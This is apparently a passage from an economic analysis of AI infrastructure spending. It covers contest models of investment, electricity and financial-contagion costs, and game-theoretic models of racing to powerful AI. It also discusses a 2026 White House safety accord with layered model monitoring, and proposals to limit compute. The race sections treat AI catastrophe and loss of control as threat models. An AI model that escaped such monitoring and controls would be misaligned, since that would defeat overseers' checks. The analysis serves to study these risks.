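### How a contest leads to the opposite answer

In the contest model from the Bank for International Settlements, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The model's result can differ from the OpenRouter study's without a calculation error in either, because the two start from different assumptions.

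In the contest, much of the extra spending only changes which firms win the dominant positions, whereas in the OpenRouter study every improvement benefits the model's users and no position is permanent. The contest also covers all firms' total investment, including data centres, once they have responded to each other, while the OpenRouter study compares how much one developer and society value a small improvement. By the study's main estimate, society values the improvement 17 percent more than the developer does, but that doesn't mean investment should be 17 percent higher.

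In the contest with a growing market, described earlier, a small difference in how much customers benefit can reverse the answer. With four firms, the last dollar each firm spent brought it a dollar of revenue, 43 cents of which came from rivals. That dollar was wasteful for society if customers gain 30 cents of value beyond what they pay, but if they gain 60 cents, the firms should spend more.

Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. Economists need to know how much total AI revenue grows when a large data centre opens, and how much revenue just moves from one company to another. They could learn this by comparing places and periods in which capacity grew at different speeds. Offering customers random discounts would show how much they value AI beyond its price. Developers already have the data to run such tests, but they would have to share the results.

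How long a lead lasts and how rivals react to it also matter. The OpenRouter figures show how long leads last only for model sales. The contest model will fit better if rivals answer each large investment with one of their own, and the comparison with fixed strategies will fit better if they carry on as before.

Until such evidence exists, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much the world should spend, because the results depend too heavily on how the economists describe the market.

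### Costs to people outside the industry

Neither estimate includes all the effects on people who neither build nor buy AI. Electricity is the most direct example. When data centres bid up the price of power, households pay more, but part of their loss is a gain for power producers. A power line that nobody needs, by contrast, is a loss to society as a whole.

Suppose a utility builds a $600 million connection for a data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after five years, $500 million remains unpaid. If a million households had to cover that equally, each would pay $500. A contract that requires the data centre's owner to pay the remaining cost would protect the households, provided the owner does not go bankrupt. MacCarthy thinks policymakers generally know how to write such rules.

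A sudden fall in AI spending could also harm the wider economy. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the growth in American output over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Without AI, companies' investment in equipment would have fallen. If the American spending that Klein tracks fell back to its old average, the drop would equal about 1.2 percent of GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that much of the hardware comes from abroad, so American producers would lose less than that in sales. If half of the lost spending would have gone to imports, the direct loss would be about 0.6 percent of GDP.

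Spending could fall quickly. Companies replace chips every few years, so they can cut spending sharply by keeping old chips longer, without closing a single data centre. Carpinelli and colleagues list these short replacement cycles among the risks to the economy over the next few years.

If AI spending collapsed, exporters would bear much of the loss. Aldasoro and colleagues report that five companies earned 43 percent of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier. Demand for AI has also raised the price of AI-related equipment for importing countries, which would pay less after a collapse.

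A fall in share prices could spread the damage further. AI companies made up 40 percent of the value of the American stock market in 2025, up from 24 percent in 2022. If their shares fell by a third and no others moved, the whole market would fall by 13 percent. Shareholders would have less to spend, and companies would find it harder to raise money. Lenders would suffer too. Loans to AI-related companies were 8 percent of all private credit in 2025, up from less than 2 percent in 2016.

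A company deciding whether to build another data centre has little reason to count these losses, since most of them fall on others. It also ignores the jobs and orders that its spending creates during the boom. Measuring the harm from overbuilding therefore means comparing a boom and slump with steadier investment over the same years, which nobody has done for AI. MacCarthy expects a recession after the glut and thinks the American government has no tools to prevent one, because investors are generally free to invest wherever they expect the highest return.

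## Racing toward more powerful AI, and attempts to slow the race

An accident with a very capable AI system could do far more harm than a recession, and it could destroy the rivals of the company that caused it. This risk gives developers a reason to slow down together, but a developer that trusts itself more than the others also has a reason to hurry.

### Sharing the danger

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the basic model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that nothing goes wrong, and if something does, every team gets a payoff of zero.

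Suppose two teams care only about winning, and one is ahead in skill by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its rival could win by choosing 0.2. So the leader chooses 0.4, because the rival then can't get ahead even by taking no precautions. This leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If each team valued a rival's safe AI half as much as its own, the leader could choose 0.8.

More teams make a disaster more likely because the best two are usually closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five, and the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent.

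*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed.

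The contest for market share suggests that extra investment in speed can help a firm more when it has more rivals. If two firms each put 50 units into speed and one adds another unit, its chance of winning rises by about half a percentage point. With ten firms at 10 units each, the same unit adds almost a full point, because rivals account for more of the total investment.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, a disaster costs every firm 150, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The firm that builds AGI first expects to lose 25. A firm whose rival builds it first expects to lose 75, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the gain. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if a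 rival is going to build it, each would rather build it first.

### How much faster do rivals go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate the race's excess speed. In the model, three developers start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it delays the payoff and lowers the developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

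A developer accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard of catastrophe by at least

N · r + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one-half, which gives about 8.3 percent. If one rule bound all three developers, they would accept the delay for only 0.25 percent. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5.

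| | Computing used for research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest accounts for 63 of them, or 91 percent. But that share depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first, because they reinforce each other. If each developer already counted all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest would account for only 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 percent instead of 75.

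These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate real risks. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers would use half of their computing for research and chose κ to produce that result, which attributes to the contest whatever the other causes can't explain. The common rule is also best only for the developers. It doesn't account for what customers lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

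### When rivals hold back

Rivals may also hold back without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. In the model, there is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

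Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race, and by 10 percent if they only keep pace with safety research. Both do better at the slower pace if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10 percent a year. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing does not remove the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the assurance game described earlier. When the risk is high, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint still is. Faster safety research and more patience about profits both make restraint easier to sustain.

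Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues earlier found that information could make a race more dangerous. If two teams in their model know neither their own skill nor their rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67 percent. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can't respond to what they learn about a rival's behaviour. Developers make many decisions over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. In another 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which a firm can't restart once it stops, focusing on how quickly each firm can monitor the other.

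None of these models explains why developers buy so many chips. Armstrong's teams don't buy computing power, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose their speed at no direct cost. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide resources they already have. Computing power matters most in Gan's model, but it doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Over 69 months it would grow about 2,900-fold, so the 0.06 percent that a developer used for research at the end would exceed all the computing power it had at the start.

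### Is the buildout an arms race?

Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the mathematical study of war, modelled an arms race as two countries that each add weapons in response to the other's. To apply his idea to AI, suppose each of two companies wants 60 units of computing for its own customers, plus half a unit for every unit its rival has. Each ends up with 120 units, so half of its capacity is a response to the other. If each wanted only a tenth of a unit for every unit its rival had, it would end up with about 67 units, and "arms race" would be a poor description.

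There is no good estimate of how much hyperscalers' investment responds to their rivals' investment. Bustamante and Frésard found that ordinary companies invest somewhat more when their peers do. But when Microsoft gave up data centre sites, its rivals took them over, whereas in Richardson's arms race model, countries need fewer weapons once a rival cuts back.

The label suits frontier developers better. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The signatories were describing the speed of research, but faster research also requires more chips.

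Chips also differ from weapons because they are useful even without a rival. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, its older battleships lost much of their military value. But a company can still use an old chip to serve customers after a rival buys a better one.

### Could the leader slow down alone?

In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts the share of its computing used for research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals respond by cutting theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. By Gan's formulas, the cautious developer would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1 percent.

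A more modest pause could mean giving up much less. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is ahead may do best to stop until safety research or its rival catches up. This works because the leading firm's AI is the most dangerous. But Goldstein and Salib think rivals can match a leading model within about six months, so a leader could not pause for long without losing its lead. It also can't be sure how far ahead it is, because rivals may have better models they haven't released.

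### Rivalry with China

Critics of slowing down often argue that China would benefit, as in the opinion article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). Some supporters of a slowdown share the worry. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. A RAND model that weighs the advantage of moving first against dangers such as losing control of AI suggests that countries will still have reason to accelerate.

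Rivalry with China is probably not the main reason American companies buy so many chips. If Chinese developers stopped work tomorrow, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would still be competing with each other, and their customers would still want more capacity than the companies could supply. When Ruth Porat and Mark Zuckerberg defended their companies' spending, they mostly talked about demand and returns.

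The rivalry matters more through government policy than through companies' purchasing decisions. President Trump backed more data centres on the day he announced a voluntary safety agreement, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A government that fears falling behind is less likely to restrict construction, so the rivalry can keep the buildout going even if no company buys chips because of it.

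The argument for racing China may be right, because a rule that slowed only American developers could help Chinese ones catch up, much as one developer's restraint helps its rivals. How much it helped would depend on the size of the American lead and how many advanced chips China could get. A joint limit would avoid this problem, but each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

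### Agreements between developers

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the idea. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had opposed the idea two days earlier.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that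 OpenAI did not think it had to wait for one.

Such agreements deserve suspicion under competition law, because firms can profit from mutual restraint even when there is no danger. In the growing-market contest described earlier, the four rivals could have more than doubled their profit by agreeing to spend a third as much, but their customers would have had less to buy. A court would therefore have to tell a real safety agreement from one that mainly protects profits. Gan suggests distinguishing standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

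A slowdown could also help whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

The call to slow down has not reduced hardware budgets. In October, Alphabet said it would spend significantly more in 2027, although the head of its AI laboratory had supported Amodei. A company can consistently support a slowdown and buy more chips if it uses the extra chips to serve customers rather than to improve its models faster.

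### The White House accord and proposed laws

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks the companies agreed to. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are safe, and an internal team makes sure the controls work. An outside auditor also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

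The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the companies agreed to hire auditors, form internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 they are due to have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board committee review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

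The accord doesn't limit speed or computing power, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. The accord could still make the race safer. In Gan's model, if every developer raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if developers didn't respond by also raising the share used for research from 50 to 75 percent, which takes computing away from customers.

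Congress is considering stronger measures, but none had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the whole race in Gan's scenario. Regulators would also need a way to measure capabilities that doesn't rely on the amount of computing used to train a model, because better methods keep letting developers do more with the same amount.

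### Local limits on data centres

States and towns can slow construction without waiting for Congress, as Texas and New York have done. But a developer that can't build in one state may build in another, so local limits reduce total construction only if suitable sites and power are scarce elsewhere too. Companies that expect more states to act may also hurry to secure sites first.

Under a ban on new data centers, companies could still put new chips in existing ones. The ban would also make power connections scarcer, giving companies more reason to replace working chips, since they could earn more from each connection with better hardware. Local limits can therefore protect residents from higher electricity bills but also lead companies to retire chips sooner.

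### Would limiting chips help?

A limit on chips could reduce waste if companies are mainly taking business from each other. In the contest for a fixed prize of 100, two firms each spent 25 and earned 25. If a rule capped each firm's spending at 15, each would earn 35 and customers would lose nothing. But customers currently want more computing than companies can supply, so a strict limit would leave some unserved and raise rents for everyone else. If the government handed out permits to buy chips, companies might also spend heavily on lobbying for them.

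Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of the effect. If computing power stopped growing at the start of the race and developers still used half of it for research, the race would last about 32 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 63 percent. However, developers could respond by moving chips from serving customers to research. If they used 95 percent of their computing power for research, the race would last only 23 months, though real developers could not go that far without losing the revenue that pays for their chips.

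The calculation assumes that safety research would lose nothing when computing stopped growing, which favors the limit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving firms fewer resources always delays AGI but may raise or lower the risk of catastrophe when it arrives. Developers would also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, though more slowly because they would have fewer chips for experiments.

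The final training of a leading model uses only a small part of a large developer's chips, so a limit on the total number of chips would probably affect customers well before it prevented a dangerous model. Limiting the share used for research would address the danger more directly. But inspectors would then have to know how the chips were used as well as how many there were, and companies could still build more data centres than their customers needed.
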